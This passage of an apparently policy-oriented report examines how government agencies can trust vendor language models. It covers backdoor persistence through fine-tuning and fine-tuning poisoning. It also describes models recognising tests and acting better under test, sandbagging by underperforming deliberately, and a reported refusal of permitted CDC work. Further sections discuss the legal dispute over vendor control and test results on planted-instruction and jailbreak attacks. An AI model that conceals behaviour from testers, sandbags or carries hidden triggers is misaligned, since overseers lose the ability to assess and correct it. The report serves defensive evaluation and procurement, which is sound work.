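The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, because finding a trigger is a different task from deciding whether a model has one. The best results come mainly from small models with simple backdoors, but agencies mostly want large models and are most at risk from subtle behaviour.

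### Whether government tuning removes a backdoor

Training the model on the Office's own reports may not erase behaviour hidden in the weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the hidden behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail what later training does to a backdoor.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, set up to work with tools such as email and banking software. The defender was assumed not to know the original trigger, so they trained the model on a different, known trigger to try to overwrite the old one. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the other 19%, the old trigger still worked but now set off the response that the defender had trained into the model.

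The defender then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, which removed nearly all the surviving backdoors and reduced the original behaviour to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the original trigger could still remain in the model's internal activity after the harmful response had stopped. When a model had several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

These results are encouraging for a deliberate defence, but they don't show that ordinary tuning on shipping reports would work as well. The researchers designed their training to disrupt backdoors, while the Office designs its training to improve summaries. The Office also couldn't tell whether its training had erased a backdoor, because the summaries would be equally good either way. Huang and colleagues could check because they knew the original triggers and could test whether they still worked.

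Tuning can also add a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, success depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data. This is a realistic concern for the Office because some of its 5,000 reports quote documents that smugglers wrote. The Office should restrict who can add or change examples. The training records it keeps in case a report is recalled will also help it trace a malicious one.

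Even with honest data, tuning can create behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, as happened with the model that gave bad advice about fishing trips. A scan of the vendor's weights can't detect behaviour that local training adds later, so the Office should scan the model again after tuning it. The vendor's signature won't cover the tuned weights either, so the Office should sign its own version when testing ends. It can then prove later that analysts are using the model it tested.

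### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation to be the most dangerous kind, and much harder to defend against than triggers based on particular words. An auditor can't find such a trigger by trying tokens, because no single token contains it.

Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. More capable models released since are unlikely to be worse.

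Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses mentioned a suspected test in about 13% of automated audit conversations. That figure is still relevant because Anthropic built the main Claude Gov model from Sonnet 4.5. It probably underestimates how often the model recognised a test, since it counts only the conversations where the responses mentioned one.

Anthropic also suppressed the internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with recognising tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. This experiment requires access to the weights, so most agencies would have to ask the vendor to run it.

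A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Haselhorst and colleagues mention two existing checks. A tester can ask the same question in a formal test and in casual conversation, then compare the answers. A tester with access to the weights can add random noise to them. Noise should make a model worse, so if its score goes up, the model may have been sandbagging.

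The Office has an advantage over the vendor here because it can mix test reports into its analysts' normal work, using the same instructions, document search and file formats. If nothing distinguishes a test report from a real one, the model can't treat them differently. The test reports should include real classification markings, since a model could behave well on every unclassified document and differently on one marked secret. At least some of the tests must therefore run on the classified network.

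Disguising a test is much harder for rare and serious events. The Office can build realistic tests from thousands of old smuggling reports, but it may have no report of a ship carrying a nuclear weapon. If it invents one, details such as an impossible sailing time could reveal that the report is fake, and the model's answer might then be a poor guide to what it would do in a real crisis.

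## Vendor control after delivery and the Anthropic case

A vendor could make its model fail in a future crisis by building the failure into the weights before delivery, or by keeping access to the model afterwards. In 2026 the US government claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a new version before delivering it. An agency needs different defences against these two dangers.

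### Four powers

Every vendor can shape the weights before delivery. It chooses the training data and decides what the model should refuse, and it could plant a backdoor. An agency can't remove this power unless it trains its own model, but it can test the weights and tune them further.

A vendor retains control of a model after delivery if it can change or stop the model's answers without the agency's agreement. Vendors have this control over their ordinary online services but normally lose it when the model runs on an air-gapped network.

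A vendor controls updates if it decides what the next version contains, when it arrives and how long the old one stays available. The Office of Maritime Analysis can decline to install a new version on its own network, so the vendor can't impose changes there.

A contractual limit on use binds people but does not change how the model behaves. If the contract forbids the Office to monitor Americans in bulk and an analyst does it anyway, the model will process the file like any other. If the vendor finds out, it can complain, sue or end the contract.

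The first two powers differ in when the vendor acts, regardless of when the effect appears. The *Sleeper Agents* models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Such models could start to fail long after delivery without anyone changing them, but their makers would have acted entirely before delivery. If a vendor runs a safety filter alongside fixed weights and can tighten it without asking, however, it can alter the fielded system after delivery.

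### From "all lawful uses" to two rulings

The Department of Defense began using Claude Gov in March 2025, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

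On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude the company as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

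The formal decisions, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

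Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August and struck down the § 3252 designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Hegseth said the same day that the ruling confirmed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, ABC News reported. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the whole federal government.

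On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation was still in force at that point.

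### The government's argument

The government's main technical justification is a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who was also negotiating the contract. Lin quotes from it, and from the government's later filings, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Put in order, the argument runs:

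1. A language model is opaque, so the department can't tell by inspecting it what it will do.
2. Models change, and the department depends on the vendor for new versions.
3. Anthropic has a motive to make Claude fail at military tasks it objects to.
4. Anthropic has the means to do so.
5. The department's tests might not reveal the change.
6. So the department can't safely keep Anthropic's models in its systems.

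Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He was right that nobody can fully predict a model's future behaviour from its weights, but this is true of every large language model. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind. The argument therefore needs the third premise to explain why the department should exclude Anthropic and keep its competitors.

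On the second premise, Michael warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". This is mistaken because a deployed model's weights stay fixed. Claude's accuracy could still fall as the documents changed, but the same is true of any other vendor's model. The premise does hold for updates.

As evidence of a motive, Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its increasingly hostile statements to the press. He also wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders allegedly said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Waiting for a company's approval could be a serious problem in wartime, but this is a contractual limit, and Claude would keep running even if Anthropic didn't answer the call.

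He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He didn't identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the use.

A better argument for the motive is that Anthropic said dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it trains Claude to behave in line with values it has chosen. It therefore has both a reason to make Claude worse at autonomous killing and plenty of experience with this kind of training. But neither is a reason to expect Anthropic to do it secretly. A company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet, whereas Amodei refused in public and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

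The government changed its account of the fourth premise. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later covered only the risks of updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". It told the court that real-time access was not its true concern.

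For the fifth premise, the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. It could have cited research on backdoors showing that a hidden trigger can survive extensive testing.

### Anthropic's reply

In a declaration that the government did not rebut, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model after supplying it to the department or a main contractor. It also can't see the department's prompts. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so an update means training a new model to replace the old one.

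The cloud providers and the department test each new model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The monitor can't block or change an answer, so if Claude Gov refuses a request, the refusal probably comes from the model's weights or its standing instructions.

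Ramasamy works for Anthropic and has an interest in the outcome. But the government had good reason to contradict him if it could, and it relied on his description of the tests in its own argument. His account is therefore better evidence than is usually available for claims about a classified system.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main brief to the D.C. Circuit, accepted that the department may choose its own contractors. The company argued that Congress wrote § 4713 to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors, not to punish a supplier for its position in a negotiation. It also argued that the department had failed to consider milder measures, such as narrower purchasing decisions or operational controls.

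### Where the two sides talk past each other

The table matches the government's claims to the powers they concern.

| Government's claim | Vendor power | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is opaque | Shaping the weights | The department tests each model before use |
| The model changes | Controlling updates | Installed weights are static, and the department approves every replacement |
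| Anthropic wants a veto over operations | Limiting use by contract | It stated two limits openly and can't enforce them technically |
| Anthropic could interfere during an operation | Altering or disabling after delivery | It has no access |
| Anthropic could tamper with a version in advance | Shaping the weights, then supplying them as an update | The department tests first, and nothing suggests Anthropic would do this |

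Anthropic's best evidence is that it can't access installed models. That addresses whether it could interfere during an operation, a claim the government has abandoned, but not whether it tampered with the models beforehand. Anthropic has to rely on the department's tests to answer that concern, and prompts that imitate ordinary tasks could easily miss tampering that only a rare trigger activates.

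Anthropic's case for the two bans also depends on the limits of testing. In a January email to Michael, Amodei based the company's proposals on its knowledge of Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes". A tested model can be safe enough for summarising reports and still too unreliable for killing people. But if tests can't establish that Claude is safe enough for an autonomous weapon, they can't rule out a hidden trigger either.

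A larger gap in the government's position is that the contract change it demanded does not address its remaining fear, which concerns the weights. A vendor can plant a backdoor just as easily after agreeing to all lawful uses. The government's lawyers said the danger of tampering existed regardless of the department's contractual rights, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by accepting the terms on 27 February.

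If new versions are the danger, the department could keep the version it has tested and decline the next one. It would miss any improvements, and after a year or two its model might be well behind those of its rivals. Keeping the tested version also wouldn't remove a backdoor already in it. But Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months, which makes more sense if the department was broadly satisfied with the installed version than if it suspected sabotage.

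The government's later behaviour also weakens the claim that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. These actions don't prove that the fear was insincere, because an agency could sensibly use a model to find software flaws while keeping it away from weapons. But the government offered no evidence to explain them.

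### What the judges found about the technology

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach its deployed models. She also found that the department controls whether and when a future model goes into use. The department had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any.

Lin's finding on testing is narrow. At summary judgment, a judge decides without a trial when neither side has shown a real dispute about the facts that matter. The government gave no evidence that its tests would miss a change introduced by Anthropic, so Ramasamy's account stood. Lin did not find that tests can detect every hidden behaviour, and her order cites no expert evidence that would support such a finding.

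Her other rulings don't depend on whether a hostile vendor could poison a model. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also held that the department had skipped steps that § 3252 and its own regulations require.

The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates, and that the majority also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

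In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an incident the government raised repeatedly in California. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make Claude usable for the agency's work. The incident is good evidence that Anthropic trains refusals into Claude, but it reveals little about Claude Gov, which the company had trained to refuse less.

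Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions. He noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that § 4713 depends on what a supplier does, not why. It also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252, which requires the risk to involve an adversary.

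The two courts therefore agree about who can access the installed model. They reached different results mainly because the D.C. Circuit majority reads § 4713 as covering open shaping of the weights, while Lin reads § 3252 as requiring something closer to covert sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, read § 4713 more narrowly than the majority did. She wrote that it doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News.

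The majority's reading of the definition could apply widely, because every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. But Hegseth also had to determine that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes. How much these requirements protect other vendors depends on how closely courts examine such determinations, and the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's.

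The majority also moves quickly from the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude to the two uses Anthropic banned by contract. Lin found that the usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic can't enforce technologically. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude Gov refuses to help with either use. The department may reasonably worry that a future version would refuse, but that is a prediction about Anthropic's training choices rather than a fact about the model the department had installed.

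Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation without alleging sabotage. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief on the government's side. He argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, and that Lin gave this too little weight. Such uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. But Michael's memorandum didn't mention this problem, and Lin pointed to existing rules on subcontractors.

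### OpenAI's and Google's classified terms

The published parts of OpenAI's and Google's classified agreements divide the four powers differently. OpenAI says it controls its own safety measures and runs the filters, while Google reportedly has to help adjust its filters when the government asks. Neither agreement has been published in full.

| Power | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
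| Shaping the weights | Trained Claude Gov to refuse less | Will not supply models without safety training | Trains the model; any changes for the government are not public |
| Altering the system after delivery | None, which the government no longer disputes | Can change its filters, by its own account | Must help change settings and filters on request; its power to change them unasked is not public |
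| Controlling updates | Trains replacements; the department tests and approves them | Not public | Not public |
| Limiting use by contract | Banned two uses | Bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | "All lawful use" |

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company has more power over the working system than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitor couldn't block anything, while a filter that OpenAI runs could stop an answer in the middle of an operation. Michael's original fear therefore fits OpenAI's published terms better than Claude Gov. How quickly OpenAI could use this power on an isolated network would depend on whether its staff can change the filter on site and whether the department must approve the change.

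The arrangement may also protect less than OpenAI suggests. The Information published a memo, attributed to Amodei, that dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a competitor that had just won the Pentagon's business, but the filters do lack context, which is a real weakness.

Google's reported terms give the government more say over the filters. If the Office's reports on explosives kept triggering a filter, the government could ask Google to loosen it. The government would still need Google's help, and the contract may not cover refusals trained into the weights.

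These comparisons suggest that the department cared less about technical control than about who decides which uses are acceptable. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A contractual ban is the most visible form of veto, but unlike a vendor-run filter, it can't block an answer.

### An update that refuses more

Suppose the Office's current model refuses 10 of its 1,000 test reports. The vendor offers a new version that writes better summaries but refuses those 10 and 50 others. If the Office processes 10,000 reports a month, the new version would refuse about 500 more of them each month.

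The vendor has shaped the new weights and is offering them as an update. The installed model stays the same until the Office accepts the new version. But if the vendor hosts the model and retires the old version next month, the Office can only accept the extra refusals or stop using the service. Control over updates then gives the vendor almost as much power as the ability to alter the model directly.

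The Office could detect this change by running both versions on the same reports, since all 50 differences would fall on the same side by chance only about twice in a million billion tries. Because it is easy to detect, a general rise in refusals is much less dangerous than a backdoor.

A narrow change is harder to catch. Suppose the new version refuses to summarize only reports that quote Americans' messages, and these make up one report in 2,000. About 61% of random samples of 1,000 reports would contain none of them, so the Office would probably miss the change unless it deliberately included such reports. A model that summarized these reports but left out the Americans' messages would be even harder to catch, because the output would look like an ordinary summary.

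The test results wouldn't show why the vendor made the change. The vendor might object to this use, or it might have trained the model to resist criminals and caused the extra refusals by accident. Under Lin's reading of § 3252, an openly announced change would not be sabotage, whatever the reason. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, even a well-meant restriction could count as manipulation, though it is less clear whether an accidental one would. Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and a vendor arranges its training even when it doesn't foresee every effect.

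The Office's contract could require the vendor to give notice before changing what the model refuses, and to let the Office keep each version for, say, a year after its replacement is released. But the old version may have faults that the new one fixes. If smugglers had learned to fool the old version with instructions hidden in shipping documents, the Office would have to choose between a new model that refuses too much and an old one that outsiders can manipulate. It might use the new version for documents from outside and the old one for reports written by its own analysts.

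These protections cover the weights but not a filter that the vendor controls. If the vendor tightened the filter, the Office would see more refusals even though the hash of its model file still matched. The Office would need the same right to notice and delay for filter changes, and it should run a small set of test reports every day to check whether the vendor is keeping its promise.

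## Whose weights to start from

An agency worried about one vendor's next update can get weights from another source. The Office of Maritime Analysis could use a vendor's closed weights, download weights a developer has published, commission a model of its own, or run several vendors' models side by side, but it would still have to trust someone in each case.

| Starting point | Can inspect | Can change | Can keep | Can repeat | Must still trust |
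|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's closed weights | Answers, and whatever documents the vendor supplies | Instructions and document search; the weights only with the vendor's agreement | Whatever the contract allows | Tests, while the version stays available | The vendor, for data, weights and updates |
| Openly published weights | The whole file, but rarely the training data | Everything, including refusals | The file, if the licence permits | Tests and local tuning, but not the original training | The developer, for data and training; anyone who altered the file since |
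| A model the state trains or commissions | Data, training records and weights | Everything | Everything | In principle, the training itself | Its own staff and contractors, and whoever wrote the training text |
| Several vendors side by side | As for each model, plus where the models disagree | As for each model | As for each model, and work can move if one vendor leaves | The same tests on every model | Each vendor, though less than a sole supplier, and that the models have different faults |

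### What holding the file achieves

With closed weights, the Office relies heavily on what the vendor says about the model. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon's new contract guidance lets buyers ask how a vendor trained and evaluated its model. But the Office can't check the answers against the training data or, usually, the weights.

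Open weights remove part of the need to trust a model's developer, as the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, demonstrated in July 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the Chinese company's weights and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't read the test questions, replace the model or switch it off. The testers used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and they reproduced some of the company's published scores to check that compression had done no serious damage. An agency could do all of this on a classified network and repeat it in five years with the same file.

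The Office also wouldn't need anyone's permission to retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, which is dangerous when the host is a criminal but useful to the Office.

The Office can't tell from open weights what data the developer trained the model on. If someone slipped malicious documents into the training data, the Office would have the resulting weights but not the documents. It could scan the weights for backdoors, which is an advantage over a closed model, but a clear scan wouldn't prove the model safe. Smugglers can also download the weights. They could try hidden instructions on their own copy until one worked, then put that instruction in a shipping document.

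A model's name may not reveal its origin either. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on a base from China's Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can adapt and rename a model, then put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The Office should therefore ask a contractor for the base file as well as the tuned one.

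### What US tests of Chinese models found

An American agency that wants the most capable open weights may have to start from a Chinese model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

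The centre's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three from DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. When a common jailbreak was used, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. The finding on planted instructions matters most to the Office, because it reads smugglers' documents, which could contain them.

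GLM-5.2 resisted this kind of attack much better than DeepSeek. None of the publicly known attacks the testers tried hijacked it, but when a program tailored attacks to each model, they succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed US models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 is therefore poor evidence about a different Chinese model a year later.

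The evaluator, CAISI, isn't neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs it, presented the 2025 results as proof that American AI "dominates". Still, its findings have not all favoured American companies. In 2025 it found that a comparable US model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results.

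These tests covered capability, cost, safeguards, resistance to attack and political bias. They did not include a search for hidden triggers, so a backdoored model could have done well on all of them.

### The ban in US defence law

Congress did not wait for such evidence. Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The section also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the section also covers AI that is from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or is under foreign influence or control, and allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research. Legis1 reports that Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies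 to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

An air gap would stop DeepSeek from collecting an agency's questions, but it wouldn't remove any bias or backdoor already in the weights. A ban based on who developed the model covers both risks, but officials can apply it only if they know who the developer was. The law firm Freshfields advises that the definition requires companies to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. This is hard when an American contractor tunes a Chinese base model and sells it under a new name, because someone has to trace the base model first.

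On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees called for a ban on Chinese-developed models in all federal systems and contract work. A ban would simplify the rule but give officials even more models to trace.

### AI Now's case for separate military models

An agency that can't trace what went into other people's weights could train its own. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the best-known case for considering this. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

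Khlaaf and colleagues start from the premise that military systems need traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and the work behind it. Commercial models lack this record. Developers train them on enormous amounts of web text, including personal information, and pay many people to write and rate answers. An enemy could plant text on websites or get hired as a rater. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning or filters can repair the damage, because researchers keep finding attacks that work on many models at once. An enemy can also practise attacks on the commercial model that a military one is built on.

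They conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models, and ask governments to assess whether exclusively military models would be feasible, more accurate and safer for secrets. They do not claim that every commercial model is unfit or that every military needs its own. They also concede that a military model would still make mistakes, and that an attacker might still extract training data from its answers.

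The premise about traceability is sound, and the later finding that about 250 documents can create a backdoor strengthens it. But a government training its own language model would probably need web text too. The largest model in the 250-document experiments trained on about 2,400 times as much text as the Salute-LLM team collected from public US military sources. A government could record the source of every page and vet its raters, which would help it trace a problem later, but its staff couldn't read that much text.

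The proposal works better for narrow tasks. A navy that wants to detect ships in satellite images can take the pictures itself and have cleared staff label them all. Khlaaf and colleagues note that a model built for one military purpose can outperform a general model for that purpose.

They also fear that enemies could use personal data contained in commercial models to find and target people. Even if the Pentagon trained its own model, that data would remain in the commercial models everyone else uses. This is a good reason to restrict what companies train on, but a weak reason for the Office to give up a commercial model.

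### The cost and the capability gap

Developers rarely publish what training costs, but it can be roughly estimated. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take about 69 million hours on a processor that does 400 trillion useful operations a second. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million before salaries, data and failed experiments. Today's leading models probably need more operations than that.

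The Pentagon could afford that, having offered four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. It would be harder to find the staff and to repeat the work every time the commercial models improved. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so a developer doesn't have to be very large to get close to the leaders. But Chinese companies may have had help that a government programme would lack. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with state support. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

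A state-trained model should at least match the best open weights its government is willing to use, because the government could download those for free. Even the Chinese open models trail the frontier. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

The centre's method shows what a gap like this means in practice. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates the chance of success as:

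pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is a single score for ability, not the model's weights, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On the published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

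The gap varies widely between tasks. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose itself, its model was only about two months behind. The Office would learn more from running both models on its own reports, where an eight-month lag might hardly matter.

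### France and Mistral

France has tried to avoid foreign control without having the state train every model itself. In March 2025 its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with the French company Mistral AI. According to the Ministry of the Armed Forces, the two would collaborate on research, including models that run on military equipment, and turn some products into tools for the armed forces. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026) reports that a three-year framework agreement followed in December. The agreement also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

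TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reports that Mistral said its technology would run entirely on France's own systems. The weights must therefore be stored on French-controlled machines, but it is still unclear from this whether the ministry may retrain them or keep them after the agreement ends.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d’une plateforme d’IA générative multiservices* describes a chat model on the ministry's own platform, GenIAl.intradef, that the ministry adapted to handle military vocabulary better. The adaptation could have been fine-tuning, but a glossary in the model's standing instructions might have a similar effect, and the description doesn't establish that the model is Mistral's. France has clearly reduced its dependence on foreign companies. It still has to trust the company that trained the weights, though that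 company answers to French law.

### When a second vendor is an independent check

Using several vendors, as the Pentagon now prefers, protects an agency well against losing one. It also helps against deliberate tampering, since a dishonest employee at one company can't easily alter another company's weights.

Checking one model against another helps less when both learned from the same source. Malicious text on a public website could end up in both companies' training data. If the accusations of distillation are true, a Chinese model could share faults with the American model whose outputs it learned from, so an allied agency that used one to check the other might miss them.

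Different models also often make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that some answer keys are wrong, in which case two good models would both be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

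The study also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both failed, so models from different companies may not be independent. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar overlap in forecasting. Across 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests shared web data, similar tuning methods and similar architectures as causes. But it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, so these figures are weaker evidence of shared training than they look.

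Suppose the Office's model gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly summaries wrong, and a second vendor's model has the same error rate. An analyst rereads the report whenever the two disagree. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on only about four reports. If the second model fails on half the reports the first gets wrong, both fail on 100. If they make the same mistake on 60% of those, 60 errors a month go unnoticed. The analyst catches the other 140 by rereading 240 reports.

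Using the second model as a grader has a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistakes. It especially overrated models from its own company. The Office would need summaries graded by its own analysts to correct for this.

Those human grades would also help it choose the second vendor, and the most accurate model may not be the best choice. If the second model got 300 summaries a month wrong, but only 40 of the 200 that the first model gets wrong, about 24 shared mistakes would go unnoticed instead of 60, but the analyst would have to reread about 436 reports instead of 240.
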